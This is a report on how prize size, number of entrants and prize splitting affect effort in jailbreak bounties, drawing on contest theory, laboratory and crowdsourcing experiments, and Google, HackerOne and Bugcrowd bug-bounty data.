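Halac and colleagues show that a sponsor can sometimes get more effort by hiding successes until the end and splitting the prize equally among everyone who succeeded. In a two-person example with two rounds, the target has a 50% chance of being breakable, and each attempt on a breakable target works half the time. If both people fail in the first round of an open contest, each then puts the chance that the target is breakable at 20% and, with a $25,000 prize, will try again only if that costs $1,875 or less. In the hidden version, someone who has failed still thinks there is a one in six chance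 that the other person has succeeded, which would mean that the target is breakable and half the prize is still available. This person will try again at a cost of up to about $2,600.

Hiding successes and sharing the prize are both necessary. If the first person to succeed won the whole prize, a hidden success would leave nothing for anyone else to win. According to Columbia Business School, Halac advises organizers in the general case to start with an open winner-takes-all contest and switch later to a hidden one with a shared prize, making the switch sooner when success is less likely.

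### How large a prize, and how many

In the full model of Gersbach and colleagues, people also differ in what searching costs them. Each person knows their own cost but only the distribution of other people's. Anyone whose cost is below a cutoff searches, and a larger prize or an easier search raises the cutoff.

Inviting more people can lower the chance of a find, since each expects more competition. In one example, the chance drops from 31% with two people invited to 29% with four. But that example assumes that everyone who searches is certain to succeed. When each searcher's chance of success is low enough, inviting more people always helps, so this is a small concern for a sponsor with a well-defended model.

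Even a huge crowd can't guarantee a find if searching costs everyone something. In another example, each searcher succeeds half the time, and searching costs each person between a quarter of the prize and one and a quarter times the prize. The chance of a find is 48% with ten people invited, 74% with a hundred and 79% with a thousand, and it never passes 80%. The prize here is twice what the person with the lowest cost needs to break even, and the illustration above gave the same 80% limit. Only a bigger prize, or people willing to search without pay, can raise that limit.

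For a very large crowd, the model also gives a formula for the best prize. If the find is worth *W* to the sponsor and the cheapest searcher's cost is *c*, the sponsor should offer

$$V^*=\frac{W\,c\,\ln(Wp/c)}{Wp-c}$$

Suppose that learning of a jailbreak is worth $100,000 to a company and the lowest cost of searching for one is $500. If each searcher has a 10% chance of finding it, the best prize is about $15,800, and the probability that someone succeeds is 95%. If each searcher's chance is 2%, the best prize rises to about $46,200 and the probability of success falls to 75%. At 1%, the best prize is $69,300 and the probability is 50%. At 0.5%, no prize is worth offering. So a sponsor should pay more for harder targets and accept that it will miss more of their weaknesses, until the target is so hard that it should offer no prize. The formula puts no value on an unclaimed prize, but a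 company that wanted evidence of safety would have reason to offer more.

Splitting a fixed sum into several prizes lowers participation in this model. The second prize is paid only if at least two people succeed, so moving money into it reduces what each searcher can expect to win. But the sponsor doesn't always want the highest possible participation. Gersbach and colleagues give a case with two potential searchers, both sure to succeed if they search, and an object worth twice the total prize money. The sponsor's expected net benefit is 0.89 times the total prize money with a single prize, and 0.96 times with a split of three quarters to one quarter. The single prize attracts more searching than the find is worth, and with a split, the sponsor often keeps the second prize. A sponsor who can choose the total could do just as well with a smaller single prize.

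Ghosh and Kleinberg (2014), in *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about splitting the prize money. People in their model also choose only whether to take part, but more work would not improve their entries. The model describes someone who already has a promising jailbreak and is deciding whether to write it up. Each person's entry quality and cost of taking part are drawn together from a known distribution, independently of other people's. If everyone's cost is the same, the sponsor does best with many equal prizes, each slightly larger than that cost. With $25,000 to spend and a cost of $500, that means somewhat fewer than 50 prizes.

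The two papers reach different conclusions because they assume different payment rules. In Ghosh and Kleinberg's model, the sponsor ranks the entries and pays the top ones regardless of quality. The weakest entrant, who joins last, would have no hope of winning a single prize but a fair chance of winning one of 45. A pass/fail bounty pays nothing for placing thirtieth. Equal prizes for the top ranks could therefore suit a leaderboard, while a universal jailbreak bounty is closer to the Gersbach model.

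Ghosh and Kleinberg find that when people differ in their cost of entering as well as in quality, the best entry under a single prize is on average at least a third as good as the best entry under the ideal set of prizes. The sponsor doesn't need to know anything about the entrants to get this result.

### Whether to limit entry

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, argues that a research sponsor should limit entry because each researcher does less as the number of competitors grows. Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999), in *Acquisition Reform*, describe the model. Identical firms have a fixed number of periods, and in each one a firm can pay a set cost for an idea whose quality is random and independent of the others. At the end, every firm submits its best idea, and the best of these wins. A firm's best strategy is to keep paying for ideas until it has one above a certain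 quality. The sponsor can get an efficient amount of research by limiting the number of firms and charging an entry fee.

Ozdenoren and Erkurt solve a version without a time limit, which makes it easy to calculate how much additional entrants discourage each other. With *N* entrants, a prize of *V* and a cost of *c* per attempt, each entrant stops at its first idea in the top *Nc/V* of the distribution. If an attempt costs $50 and the prize is $10,000, each of ten entrants stops at an idea in the top 5%, which takes 20 attempts on average. With twenty entrants, each stops at an idea in the top 10%, which takes ten. In both cases the entrants make 200 attempts in total on average, at a combined cost of $10,000, which equals the prize.

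They also correct Taylor, whose derivation left out one effect of competition. With a time limit and cheap attempts, an additional rival can make everyone keep trying for a better idea, because there is still a profit to be won and a mediocre idea is less likely to win it. More competition still discourages people when attempts are expensive or there are many contestants.

The case for limiting entry may not apply well to jailbreak bounties. Taylor's sponsor always has a winner and worries about the quality of the winning entry, whereas a bounty sponsor worries that nobody will win. If each person does a fixed amount of work, as in the illustration above, turning some away only lowers the chance that someone finds a jailbreak. Limits make more sense if people would otherwise work fewer hours, or if the sponsor has other reasons to restrict access to the target.

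### Experts and novices

Every entrant in the illustration has the same chance of success. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, drop that assumption for software bugs. Their model has expert and non-expert ethical hackers, plus malicious hackers who want to exploit the same bugs. A severe bug exists only with some probability *K*. Non-experts can't find severe bugs at any cost, so no bounty persuades them to look. In the main case, experts look only for severe bugs, and the effort of each is

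$$\frac{K\,(r+b)}{(n+m)\,c}$$

where *b* is the bounty, *r* the value of the reputation that comes with a find, *c* a measure of how costly effort is, and *n* and *m* the numbers of experts and malicious hackers. Because reputation counts too, effort rises less than in proportion to the bounty. If a find is worth $25,000 in reputation, doubling a $25,000 bounty raises an expert's effort by 50%.

If the company can choose how many experts to invite, the best number depends only on how many malicious hackers it expects. Under the model's formula, it is a little under half as many, or about 50 experts for 100 attackers. This advice is less useful for jailbreaks than it looks, because the model assumes that somebody always finds a severe bug if it exists. The experts' and attackers' chances of finding it first add up to one, so a bounty can only change who does. This is a reasonable way to model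 a race against criminals, but a sponsor can't use it to estimate how likely an existing weakness is to go unnoticed.

Gersbach and colleagues also allow for the task being too hard for anyone, but they let people differ in their chance of success and assume everyone knows these differences. People with a better chance are willing to search at a higher cost. Inviting only the best searchers can raise or lower the chance that someone succeeds, depending on how much the people left out would have discouraged them. All of this still assumes that one searcher's success is independent of another's, so a crowd that tries the same few ideas will find less than the formulas imply.

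## Tests of contest theory in laboratories and on crowdsourcing platforms

If a jailbreak competition departs from the ten predictions, the cause could be peculiar to attacking AI models, or the predictions could fail for contests in general. Economists have tested the same contest models with small cash prizes in laboratories and on websites where people compete to translate documents or write software. Bigger prizes attract more people in these tests. But people in laboratories compete much harder than the models predict, and the best field experiment found no sign that a bigger prize made each person work harder.

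### Laboratory contests

Researchers can rarely measure effort outside a laboratory, but in most laboratory contests effort is money, which they can measure exactly. Millner and Pratt (1989) were the first to test the Tullock model this way. They put people in pairs, changed the pairs every round, and let each person spend money to improve their chance of winning an $8 prize. The model predicts that each person will spend $2. On average people spent significantly more, and the amount varied a lot from person to person.

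Economists call this overbidding, and it is very common. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviews 30 experiments on Tullock contests between equally placed entrants. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than the model predicts. The median excess was 72%, and the range across those 28 was 10% to 256%. The model predicts that entrants in a four-person contest will together spend 75% of the prize, so with a 72% excess they would spend $129 to win $100. People lost money on average in several of the experiments, including the one by Morgan and colleagues, in which they could choose whether to enter.

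According to Sheremeta, people overbid in all-pay contests too, but average effort in rank-order tournaments is close to what theory predicts. This gives some reason to expect the theory to hold for jailbreak competitions with ranked leaderboards, the format closest to a tournament.

People also respond to rivals less than they should. Lim and colleagues (2012), whose results Sheremeta reports, ran Tullock contests with two, four and nine entrants and found overbidding of 30%, 61% and 230%. Expressed as shares of the prize, those rates look like this:

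| Entrants | Predicted spending per person | Actual spending per person | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 65% |
| 4 | 19% | 30% | 121% |
| 9 | 10% | 33% | 293% |

According to contest theory, each person should have cut their spending by about 60% as the group grew from two to nine, but they hardly cut it at all. Together, nine people spent almost three times the prize's value. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) revisits the data from all 30 experiments and finds that overbidding also rises with the number of contestants.

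### Why people spend too much

Some of the overbidding is probably error. Sheremeta had groups of four compete for a prize of 120 tokens, for which the model predicts that each person will spend 22.5. People who could spend up to 60 tokens spent 29.3 on average, and those who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. Random choices would average 30 and 20, close to the observed amounts. The two experiments in the review that found no significant overbidding also capped spending well below the prize, which limits how much a confused person can overbid.

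The prize was the same in both of Sheremeta's groups, so the budget alone changed spending by about 40%. A bigger budget also makes people richer, and they may spend more for that reason. In a jailbreak competition, the closest equivalent to a budget is free time, which may well influence effort as much as the prize does.

Errors like these cost little, so people don't have much reason to correct them. In a four-person contest, someone who spends twice the predicted amount while the others spend the predicted amount gives up less than 4% of the prize on average. People often learn only whether they won or lost, which depends heavily on luck. Spending falls with experience but stays above the prediction.

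People also seem to enjoy winning. After 30 rounds of another four-person contest, Sheremeta asked people to bid for a prize of zero. He told them beforehand that they would have to pay their bids and would get nothing for winning, but more than 40% still bid something. Those who bid more had also tended to spend more when the prize was real, with a correlation of 0.31. Some may have been confused or felt that the experimenter expected a bid.

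If winning is worth an extra amount *w* in itself, the Tullock formula for each person's effort becomes

$$x=\frac{(n-1)\,(V+w)}{n^2\,c}$$

where *V* is the prize, *n* the number of entrants and *c* the cost of a unit of effort. Entrants then work harder than the money alone would justify, but they respond less to a change in it. Suppose that enjoyment explains the whole 72% excess, so that *w* is 0.72 times the prize. If the sponsor doubles the prize and *w* stays the same, effort rises by 58% instead of 100%. Nobody has established that *w* stays the same, and winning a famous prize may feel better than winning an obscure one.

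Another explanation is that people care about beating others and not just about their own earnings. According to Sheremeta, Mago and colleagues (2012) estimated that 67% of their subjects sought status in this way. People may also overestimate small chances of winning. That could help explain why overbidding grows with the number of entrants, but it can't be the main cause. With a standard estimate of the bias, predicted effort rises only from 6% to 7% of the prize in a 15-person contest and falls by almost half in a two-person contest.

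Red-teamers spend their own time, whereas most laboratory subjects spend money that the experimenter has just given them. Subjects spent less of the money when Price and Sheremeta (2012) made them earn it first, so 72% is probably too high an estimate for a real competition. Pairs who decide together spend 25% less than individuals, which is closer to the theory's prediction and may matter for events that teams enter. Spending also moved towards the prediction when Chowdhury and colleagues (2012) divided the prize in proportion to effort instead of giving all of it to one winner by lottery. Gray Swan's shared pools similarly divide the money by number of breaks, so people may overspend less on them than on a winner-take-all prize.

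### Uneven effort without uneven skill

In the standard Tullock contest, theory predicts that people in identical positions will all spend the same amount. Chowdhury and colleagues ran one with a prize of 80 tokens, where the predicted spending was 15 tokens each. Average spending differed widely between people, and the same person often spent very different amounts from round to round.

Attitudes to risk and loss explain part of this, since people who dislike either spend less. Price and Sheremeta found that women spent 25% more than men. Several experiments have also found that people spend more after winning a round, even though the result doesn't affect the next round.

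In competition records, a few people usually make a large share of the attempts, and skill may not be the only reason. Effort in laboratory contests is very uneven even when everyone has the same chance of winning per dollar spent, so some of the heaviest users of a jailbreak platform may enjoy competing more than other people do.

When experimenters do give some entrants an advantage, total effort falls, as the theory predicts. Sheremeta lists five experiments with this result.

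### Randomised rewards on Taskcn

The best field evidence on prize size comes from Taskcn, a Chinese website where people post tasks and choose a winner from the solutions that others send in. The winner gets 80% of the reward, the site keeps the rest, and the other contestants get nothing. For *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions* (2014), Liu, Yang and colleagues posted 120 translation tasks and 28 small programming tasks there in June 2009. They randomly set the reward at either 100 or 300 yuan, about $15 or $44. The site's median reward for such work was 100 yuan, and 300 yuan was at the 90th percentile. Raters who didn't know the hypotheses then scored the solutions from 1 to 7.

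Most of the 3,671 translations came straight from translation software. Only 533 were valid, meaning that a person wrote them without copying someone else's. The elasticities in the table are calculated from the average counts.

| Solutions per task | 100 yuan | 300 yuan | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All translations | 26 | 35 | about 0.3 |
| Valid translations | 3 | 6 | about 0.6 |
| Valid programs | 3 | 5 | about 0.5 |

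The figures for valid work fall within the predicted range of one half to one, but they are rough because the counts are small. They may also overstate what a sponsor would gain by raising every prize. Liu and colleagues posted eight tasks a day on a site that normally received about 12 new ones, so the 300-yuan tasks could have drawn translators away from the 100-yuan tasks. A jailbreak competition that doubles its prize may likewise draw people from other competitions without increasing the total number of active red-teamers.

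The higher reward also brought better translations. Valid translations scored 0.33 points higher, and the best one for each task scored 0.29 points higher, although the second difference was only weakly significant. The quality of programs did not differ significantly. Many translators had entered several tasks, so Liu and colleagues could compare the same person's work at both rewards. They found almost no difference (−0.03 points, give or take about a quarter of a point). Better translators had chosen the better-paid tasks, and the extra money does not seem to have made anyone try harder.

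Under the standard models, effort per person should also have risen. But quality is an imperfect measure of effort, and someone who has produced a good translation in one evening gains little from spending a second on it, whereas a red-teamer can always try another attack. The Taskcn result is therefore fairly strong evidence that prizes change who enters, and weaker evidence that they don't change how long people work.

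For 80 of the translation tasks, Liu and colleagues also posted their own excellent solution early, where other users could read it. The total number of submissions hardly changed, because people kept pasting in machine translations. But each task received 1.3 fewer valid translations on average, and those scored about 0.6 points lower. In the models with unequal ability, a strong rival mainly deters weaker entrants. On Taskcn, the better translators stayed away, perhaps because they had other tasks to choose from and were the only ones who checked earlier submissions. An early leader on a public scoreboard could deter skilled red-teamers in the same way.

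Harder translations attracted fewer people. For each extra point of difficulty on a seven-point scale, a task drew 2.6 fewer submissions, including about one fewer valid submission. Prediction 4, that difficulty leaves entry unchanged, assumes that everyone can cut back on effort. But translators have to finish the whole document to have any chance of winning, so a harder text raises the minimum effort needed to compete. The same is true of an all-or-nothing jailbreak bounty. On a leaderboard that counts breaks, people can do as little as they like, so prediction 4 is more likely to hold.

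Liu and colleagues needed to randomize rewards because Taskcn's ordinary records are misleading. An earlier analysis of those records by Yang and colleagues (2008) found only a weak link between reward and number of submissions, and found that people offered more money for tasks that needed more skill. If harder tasks attract fewer entrants and sponsors pay more for them, a real effect of money may not show up in the records. The same bias affects any comparison between jailbreak competitions whose sponsors raised prizes as models became harder to break.

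The effect of much larger prizes on entry is less certain. In *Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions*, DiPalantino and Vojnovic (2009) model users who choose among many contests and conclude that participation grows with the logarithm of the reward. Each doubling of the reward then adds the same number of people, so the percentage increase shrinks as a contest grows. Taskcn's records fit this model better when the analysis focuses on experienced users. If valid translations followed the same pattern, tripling the reward again, to 900 yuan, would raise them from six to nine per task, an elasticity of about 0.4.

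### More rivals on TopCoder

TopCoder runs programming contests in which entrants have 75 minutes to solve three problems, and a correct solution earns more points the sooner it arrives. The company divides entrants into "rooms" of up to 20, and any cash prizes depend on rank within the room. The number of rivals in a room varies almost by accident, because some people sign up and don't appear. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) compared rooms that had worked on the same problem, across 645 problems and 9,661 room contests, and adjusted for the entrants' past ratings.

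The average score was 283, and each additional rival lowered it by about five points. Going from 15 entrants to 20 would therefore lower it by about 25 points, or 9%. The Tullock model with constant returns predicts that effort per person would fall by 24%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because everyone had the same 75 minutes and could vary only how hard they concentrated. But scores did fall as rivals were added, as the model predicts, whereas people in the laboratory contests of Lim and colleagues barely reacted to extra rivals.

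A sponsor who needs one good solution cares more about the best score than the average. Extra rivals can lower the best score by discouraging everyone a little, or raise it by adding another chance that somebody has the right idea. Boudreau and colleagues found that discouragement mattered more on problems with a standard solution method. On problems that combined several fields of knowledge, the extra chance mattered more, and the best score rose with the number of rivals.

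In one example of a standard problem, entrants had to calculate how many playing cards it takes to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table. TopCoder received 264 solutions, and 82% were correct. Another problem, about strategy in three-a-side basketball, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a solution and 47 passed the tests. One entrant said afterwards that almost everyone who solved it had used a different approach.

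Breaking a well-defended model is surely more like the basketball problem, since nobody knows beforehand which approach will work. That supports the earlier argument against limiting entry to a hard bounty. But 99% of the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the evidence can't show whether a thousand red-teamers would do better than a hundred.

The average also combines different effects on strong and weak entrants. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) found that most TopCoder entrants did worse as rivals were added, while the most skilled did better. A theoretical paper, *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, gives a possible reason. With more entrants, the best rival submission is likely to be better, so a strong entrant has to do more to win. The paper corrects an earlier model in which every entrant worked less as the number of entrants grew. A large open competition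 may therefore get more out of its best red-teamers while discouraging the rest.

The evidence on whether money improves performance on TopCoder is mixed. Only about a third of these contests offered cash, and the company's executives told Boudreau and colleagues that entrants performed about equally well without it, though this was an impression rather than an experimental result. Archak (2010), cited by Liu and colleagues, found that larger rewards on TopCoder were associated with better solutions. TopCoder is also unusual because companies such as Google and Facebook encourage some job applicants to obtain a TopCoder rating. A red-teamer who wants a job at an AI company may similarly care more about a high rank than a few hundred dollars.

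### When people doubt that effort will help

A prize can only increase effort if people think that effort might win it. Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, ran randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks and had no effect on others. They argue that this is because a bonus works only where trying harder produces better results, and that workers' behaviour also depends on how likely they think they are to be paid.

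Beliefs matter even more for a target that people think is unbreakable. In the earlier example of a search that may be hopeless, a $25,000 prize makes an hour of work worth $100 to someone who thinks the target has a 50% chance of being breakable, but only $2 to someone who thinks the chance is 1%. Doubling the prize adds $100 for the first person and $2 for the second, who still won't start if an hour of work costs $50.

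If a sponsor doubles the bounty on a model known to be hard to jailbreak and attracts no new entrants, that does not necessarily contradict contest theory. The sponsor would first have to find out whether people thought the task was possible. Evidence that someone had come close, such as a partial success in an earlier round, might attract more effort than the extra money.

### How the ten predictions fared

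Four of the predictions have no direct test in these studies. The conclusion about entry relies mainly on evidence from Taskcn, where the prizes were small and the tasks were certainly possible.

| Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Total effort rises in proportion to the prize | Supported in direction only | On Taskcn, three times the reward brought about twice as many valid translations, with no sign of more effort per person |
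| 2. Entry rises, with an elasticity between one half and one | Supported | About 0.6 for valid translations and 0.5 for valid programs |
| 3. Effort per entrant accounts for the rest of the response | Contradicted, if quality reflects effort | The same translators did no better work for the higher reward |
| 4. A harder task leaves entry and hours unchanged | Contradicted for entry | Harder translations drew fewer people, though difficulty probably raised the fixed cost too |
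| 5. A higher fixed cost reduces entry and lengthens work | No direct test | |
| 6. Weaker entrants hold back against stronger ones, and a wide skill gap lowers total effort | Supported in direction only | Unequal ability lowers total effort in laboratories, but on Taskcn a strong early solution deterred the better translators |
| 7. More luck lowers effort | No direct test | Average effort in laboratory tournaments is close to the theory, which is indirect support |
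| 8. Effort depends on the gaps between prizes | No direct test | |
| 9. Splitting a prize shifts effort towards less able entrants | No direct test | |
| 10. People earn about as much as they could elsewhere | Contradicted | Entrants lost money on average in several laboratory experiments |

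## What happened when software bug bounties paid more

The closest thing to a real test of prize size comes from software security, where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010, after more than a decade with little change. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, used Google's internal records to compare reports from before and after the increase. Reports of the most valuable bugs rose about tenfold. The total number of bugs reported rose much less, and the higher rewards may not have caused that rise.

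### Google's reward rise

Google's rewards depend on the type of flaw and the product it affects, and they rose unevenly. The reward for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on Google's servers rose from $31,337 to $101,010 for the most sensitive applications and to $75,000 for ordinary ones. Rewards for low-priority products hardly changed.

The data cover January 2023 to December 2024 and include 957 bugs from 487 people. Wang and colleagues counted only confirmed security flaws, merged duplicates, and excluded bugs from special grants or in-person events. They compared these with bugs from two other Google programs whose rewards had stayed the same, one for abuse of its services and one for open-source software. Those programs had 367 bugs from 199 people, very few of whom moved between programs.

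They stopped at the end of 2024 because too much else changed afterwards. AI tools for finding bugs became common in 2025, and other companies raised their own rewards. OpenAI, for example, increased its top payout from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*.

After the rise in rewards, Google received an average of 48.3 bugs a month, up 37% from 35.4. The comparison programs grew by 11%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain an increase as large as Google's, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the money from a trend already under way.

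To account for trends, Wang and colleagues used a regression discontinuity. They fitted one line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts from July onwards, then measured the gap between them at July. If the program were slowly becoming more popular, both lines would slope upwards but still meet, because only a sudden change in July would leave a gap.

The estimated gap was 10 bugs a month, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 8 fewer to 28 more, so the data are compatible with no jump. That uncertainty isn't surprising with only six months of data after the change. The method is also poorly suited to work that takes months, because people who started looking in July might not have found anything until October. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested for a change in slope and found no significant one.

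The overall increase is also harder to interpret because Google split off a separate program for its Cloud products in October 2024, with similarly high rewards and some publicity. The main results combine the two programs. When Wang and colleagues removed all Cloud bugs, about 40% of the total before the split, the overall increase disappeared. They note that a large grant in December had drawn top researchers away from the remaining program, which may have hidden a real increase. Even so, the 37% figure is weak evidence that higher rewards bring in more bugs overall.

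### Why the elasticity for top bugs is above seven

The results for valuable bugs are stronger. Wang and colleagues defined "valuable" in three ways. Tier 0 bugs affect the parts of Google's systems where a flaw could have global impact. Severity measures how much damage the attack itself could do. High merit is a label that Google's reviewers give to exceptionally good reports.

They calculated a reward elasticity for each group from the percentage changes in the number of bugs and in the average reward paid. The last column of the table shows the elasticity recalculated with logarithms, the method used earlier for the Taskcn translation experiment.

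| Type of bug | Bugs a month | Average reward paid | Published elasticity (95% interval) | With logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 to 48.3 | $1,507 to $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) | 0.3 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 to 15.3 | $2,292 to $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) | 0.4 |
| High merit | 1.5 to 4.7 | $5,064 to $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) | 1.2 |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 to 3.3 | up about 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) | 2.9 |

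The published elasticity of 7.24 rests on very few bugs, so it shouldn't be read to mean that a 10% higher reward would bring 72% more top (Tier 0) bugs. Tier 0 bugs rose by three a month, and their share of all bugs rose more than sevenfold. Those two figures fit about six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after. The monthly rate therefore rose from about one third of a bug to three and a third, an increase of 900%. Dividing that by the 124% increase in rewards gives roughly 7.24.

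The elasticity would have been 4.6 if people had found nine Tier 0 bugs in the earlier period instead of six, and 15 if they had found three. The confidence interval is so wide because a difference of a few bugs changes the estimate this much.

The percentage formula also exaggerates large increases, because a tenfold rise is a 900% change while a fall to one tenth is a 90% change. With logarithms, the two changes are equal in size, and the estimate falls to 2.9.

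The elasticity estimate also depends on how the reward is measured. Wang and colleagues used what Google actually paid, which depends on the type of flaw and on bonuses and deductions, rather than the advertised maximum. That maximum rose by 222%, and dividing by that increase would give an elasticity of about 4. For all bugs together, the average payment rose partly because more of them were Tier 0 bugs, so some of the measured "price increase" reflects a change in what people found. In the comparison programs, the average payment rose by 76% even though the posted rewards had not changed.

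The direction of the Tier 0 result is much more certain than its size. The discontinuity estimate was 2.3 extra bugs a month (p = 0.03). The comparison programs had no significant increase in valuable bugs, and Google's increase remained even without Cloud bugs. The July jump in high-merit reports was borderline significant (p = 0.07), although people submitted about as many in the six months after the change as in the 18 months before it. The jump in severe bugs was not significant.

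Google changed the wording of its reward table along with the amounts. The top column used to cover applications that let an attacker take over a Google account, and it now covers "Tier 0 domains" and flaws with global impact. If reviewers sorted the earlier bugs under the old definitions, some of the increase in Tier 0 bugs could be due to relabelling. Relabelling would not explain the rise in high-merit reports.

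Even if the elasticity for 2024 is correct, it can't be used to predict the effect of raising rewards again. The flow of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs seemed to taper off in late 2025, perhaps because people had already found the easier ones.

### Who found the extra bugs

Google's bounty increase did not attract more newcomers, contrary to the Tullock model's prediction about entry. The number of people who submitted their first report each month stayed about the same through the end of 2024, as did the number of newcomers who went on to find a real bug.

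But some of the newcomers were unusually good. Those who joined after the rise found more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had, and several people accounted for the difference. Most of the newcomers who found valuable bugs had not come from another Google program. Wang and colleagues suggest that the higher rewards may have drawn experts away from other companies' programs, or made the same kind of people as before willing to work harder, but they can't tell which from their data.

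Veterans changed what they worked on. Their contribution to Tier 0 and high-merit bugs rose significantly, while their share of all bugs stayed about the same. Bugs in ordinary Google applications fell from about 29% of the total to 14%, or from roughly ten a month to seven. The rewards for many of those bugs had also risen, but by less. People seem to have compared rewards and moved towards the ones that had grown most. This resembles the result that effort in rank-order tournaments depends on the gaps between prizes.

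The Google result adds to the Taskcn experiment because bug hunters can respond to a larger reward by choosing a harder target, an option that a translator with a fixed text doesn't have. But it doesn't clearly show that individuals worked longer. Nobody recorded hours, and "veteran" meant anyone who had submitted a report since 2018, so some veterans may have stopped looking for bugs and later returned.

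### A low estimate from HackerOne

Many companies run their bounties through HackerOne, a platform that connects them with independent bug hunters. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed more than 3,800 monthly records from its programs between 2014 and 2020. After allowing for the program's age, how quickly it dealt with reports, and other differences, they estimated that a 10% larger bounty was associated with about 1% to 2% more valid reports for a typical program, an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2.

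In the main estimates, the number of valid reports a month rises by between 0.68 and 0.79 for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the bounty. At the upper figure, doubling the bounty adds about 0.55 reports a month, an increase of about 14% for the median program, which received four. For a program with 20 reports a month, the increase would be less than 3%, so the estimate shouldn't be applied to programs of every size.

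The estimate is probably too low even for the median program, because Sridhar and Ng had no measure of how severe the bugs were. Companies pay more for severe bugs, which are harder to find, so months with high average bounties may be months with a few difficult finds. Taskcn's ordinary records had the same problem. Sridhar and Ng used outside events and lagged data to correct for other variables, such as the number of new programs, but not for the bounty itself, so these techniques don't help much with this problem.

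Some of the paper's other results depend on the method. The paper finds that programs receive fewer reports as they age and that new programs don't take reports from existing ones. In an earlier thesis with the same title, Sridhar (2019) found the opposite on both points but the same elasticity.

The HackerOne estimate is close to the 0.2 for all bugs at Google. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, their agreement makes a low overall response more believable. HackerOne's program managers also told Sridhar and Ng that the best hackers respond to price, while inexperienced ones hardly do. This was only their impression, but it matches what happened at Google three years later.

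### More people but few more bugs at Bugcrowd

The Covid-19 pandemic created a natural experiment on Bugcrowd, HackerOne's main competitor, in whether attracting more people gets sponsors more findings. In the spring of 2020, many people lost their jobs or were sent home, so their time was worth less elsewhere. Under the entry model, more people should then enter at the same prize.

*The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) compared March to May of 2020 with the same months in other years.

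| March to May | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 21,157 | 53,098 | +151% |
| Valid submissions | 9,525 | 25,864 | +172% |
| Distinct bugs rewarded | 3,444 | 4,232 | +23% |
| Share of valid submissions rewarded | 36% | 16% | |

The number of active researchers rose by 72%, and each submitted about 46% more reports on average. But the number of distinct bugs rose by only 23%, after rising 21% the year before. Almost all the extra valid reports described bugs that somebody else had already reported, and Bugcrowd normally rewards only the first report of each bug.

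In programs open to everyone, valid reports more than tripled, from 5,417 to 17,429, while distinct bugs went from 1,109 to 1,145. The search model used earlier for pass/fail bounties predicts almost exactly this. If each bug has *m* finders on average, the share of valid reports that come first is

$$\frac{1-e^{-m}}{m}$$

In 2019 this share was about 20%, which gives an *m* of nearly five. People at that level already find 99% of the bugs within their reach, so tripling the search could add at most 1%, but the actual increase was 3%. Real bugs differ in difficulty, and there were surely others that this crowd couldn't find. But adding more people of the same kind, who looked in the same places, mostly produced duplicates.

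Zrahia and colleagues are more optimistic. They calculate that people would have found more than twice as many distinct bugs if companies had opened enough new programs to keep the share of reports that earned a reward at its usual 36%. This assumes that people who joined in 2020 could have found new bugs in new software. They may have been able to, but only 7% of their valid reports earned a reward, so most of those reports described bugs that others had already found.

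The earnings fit the prediction that people make about as much from a contest as they could elsewhere. The average payment per valid report fell by 66%, to $122, when outside work was scarce, then rose to $319 in 2021. Counting only programs that paid cash, the drop was 45%. The newcomers mostly left when the job market recovered. Those who joined in the spring of 2020 made 89% fewer submissions a year later, compared with drops of 43% to 62% for earlier groups.

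The pandemic changed the value of people's time but not the prize, so it can't be used to estimate a reward elasticity. It does show that a large rise in entry can add very few findings when people already find most of what they can.

### Why money moves professionals more

Sridhar and Ng conclude from the low elasticity they found that hackers are mostly after something other than money, such as experience or reputation. But the 159 bug hunters who rated the benefits of their work for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) put money first. Money scored 0.191, just ahead of learning at 0.170, while reputation came second from last at 0.048. Under the statistical model behind these scores, the chance that a bug hunter prefers one benefit to another is the first benefit's score divided by the sum of the two scores.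 Bug hunters would therefore choose money over reputation about 80% of the time, but money over learning only 53% of the time.

These motives are self-reported, and some people may be reluctant to admit that they want fame. But people can care about money and still respond little to a larger reward if they doubt that they could win it.

In the interviews, three people who specialised in severe bugs said that large rewards for those bugs mattered to them. Three others looked mainly at the payouts for low- and medium-severity bugs because they thought they were unlikely to find anything critical, so raising the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 would change nothing for them. Several interviewees said that a program's listed rewards were a poor guide to their earnings, which depended more on how many bugs they could find. When choosing between programs, people rated the range of products they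 could test as more important than the reward.

Most bug hunters also do this work on the side. More than half of those surveyed spent less than ten hours a week on it, and about a tenth spent more than 30. Of the 115 who reported their bounty income, 90 earned less than $30,000 a year and 12 earned at least $75,000.

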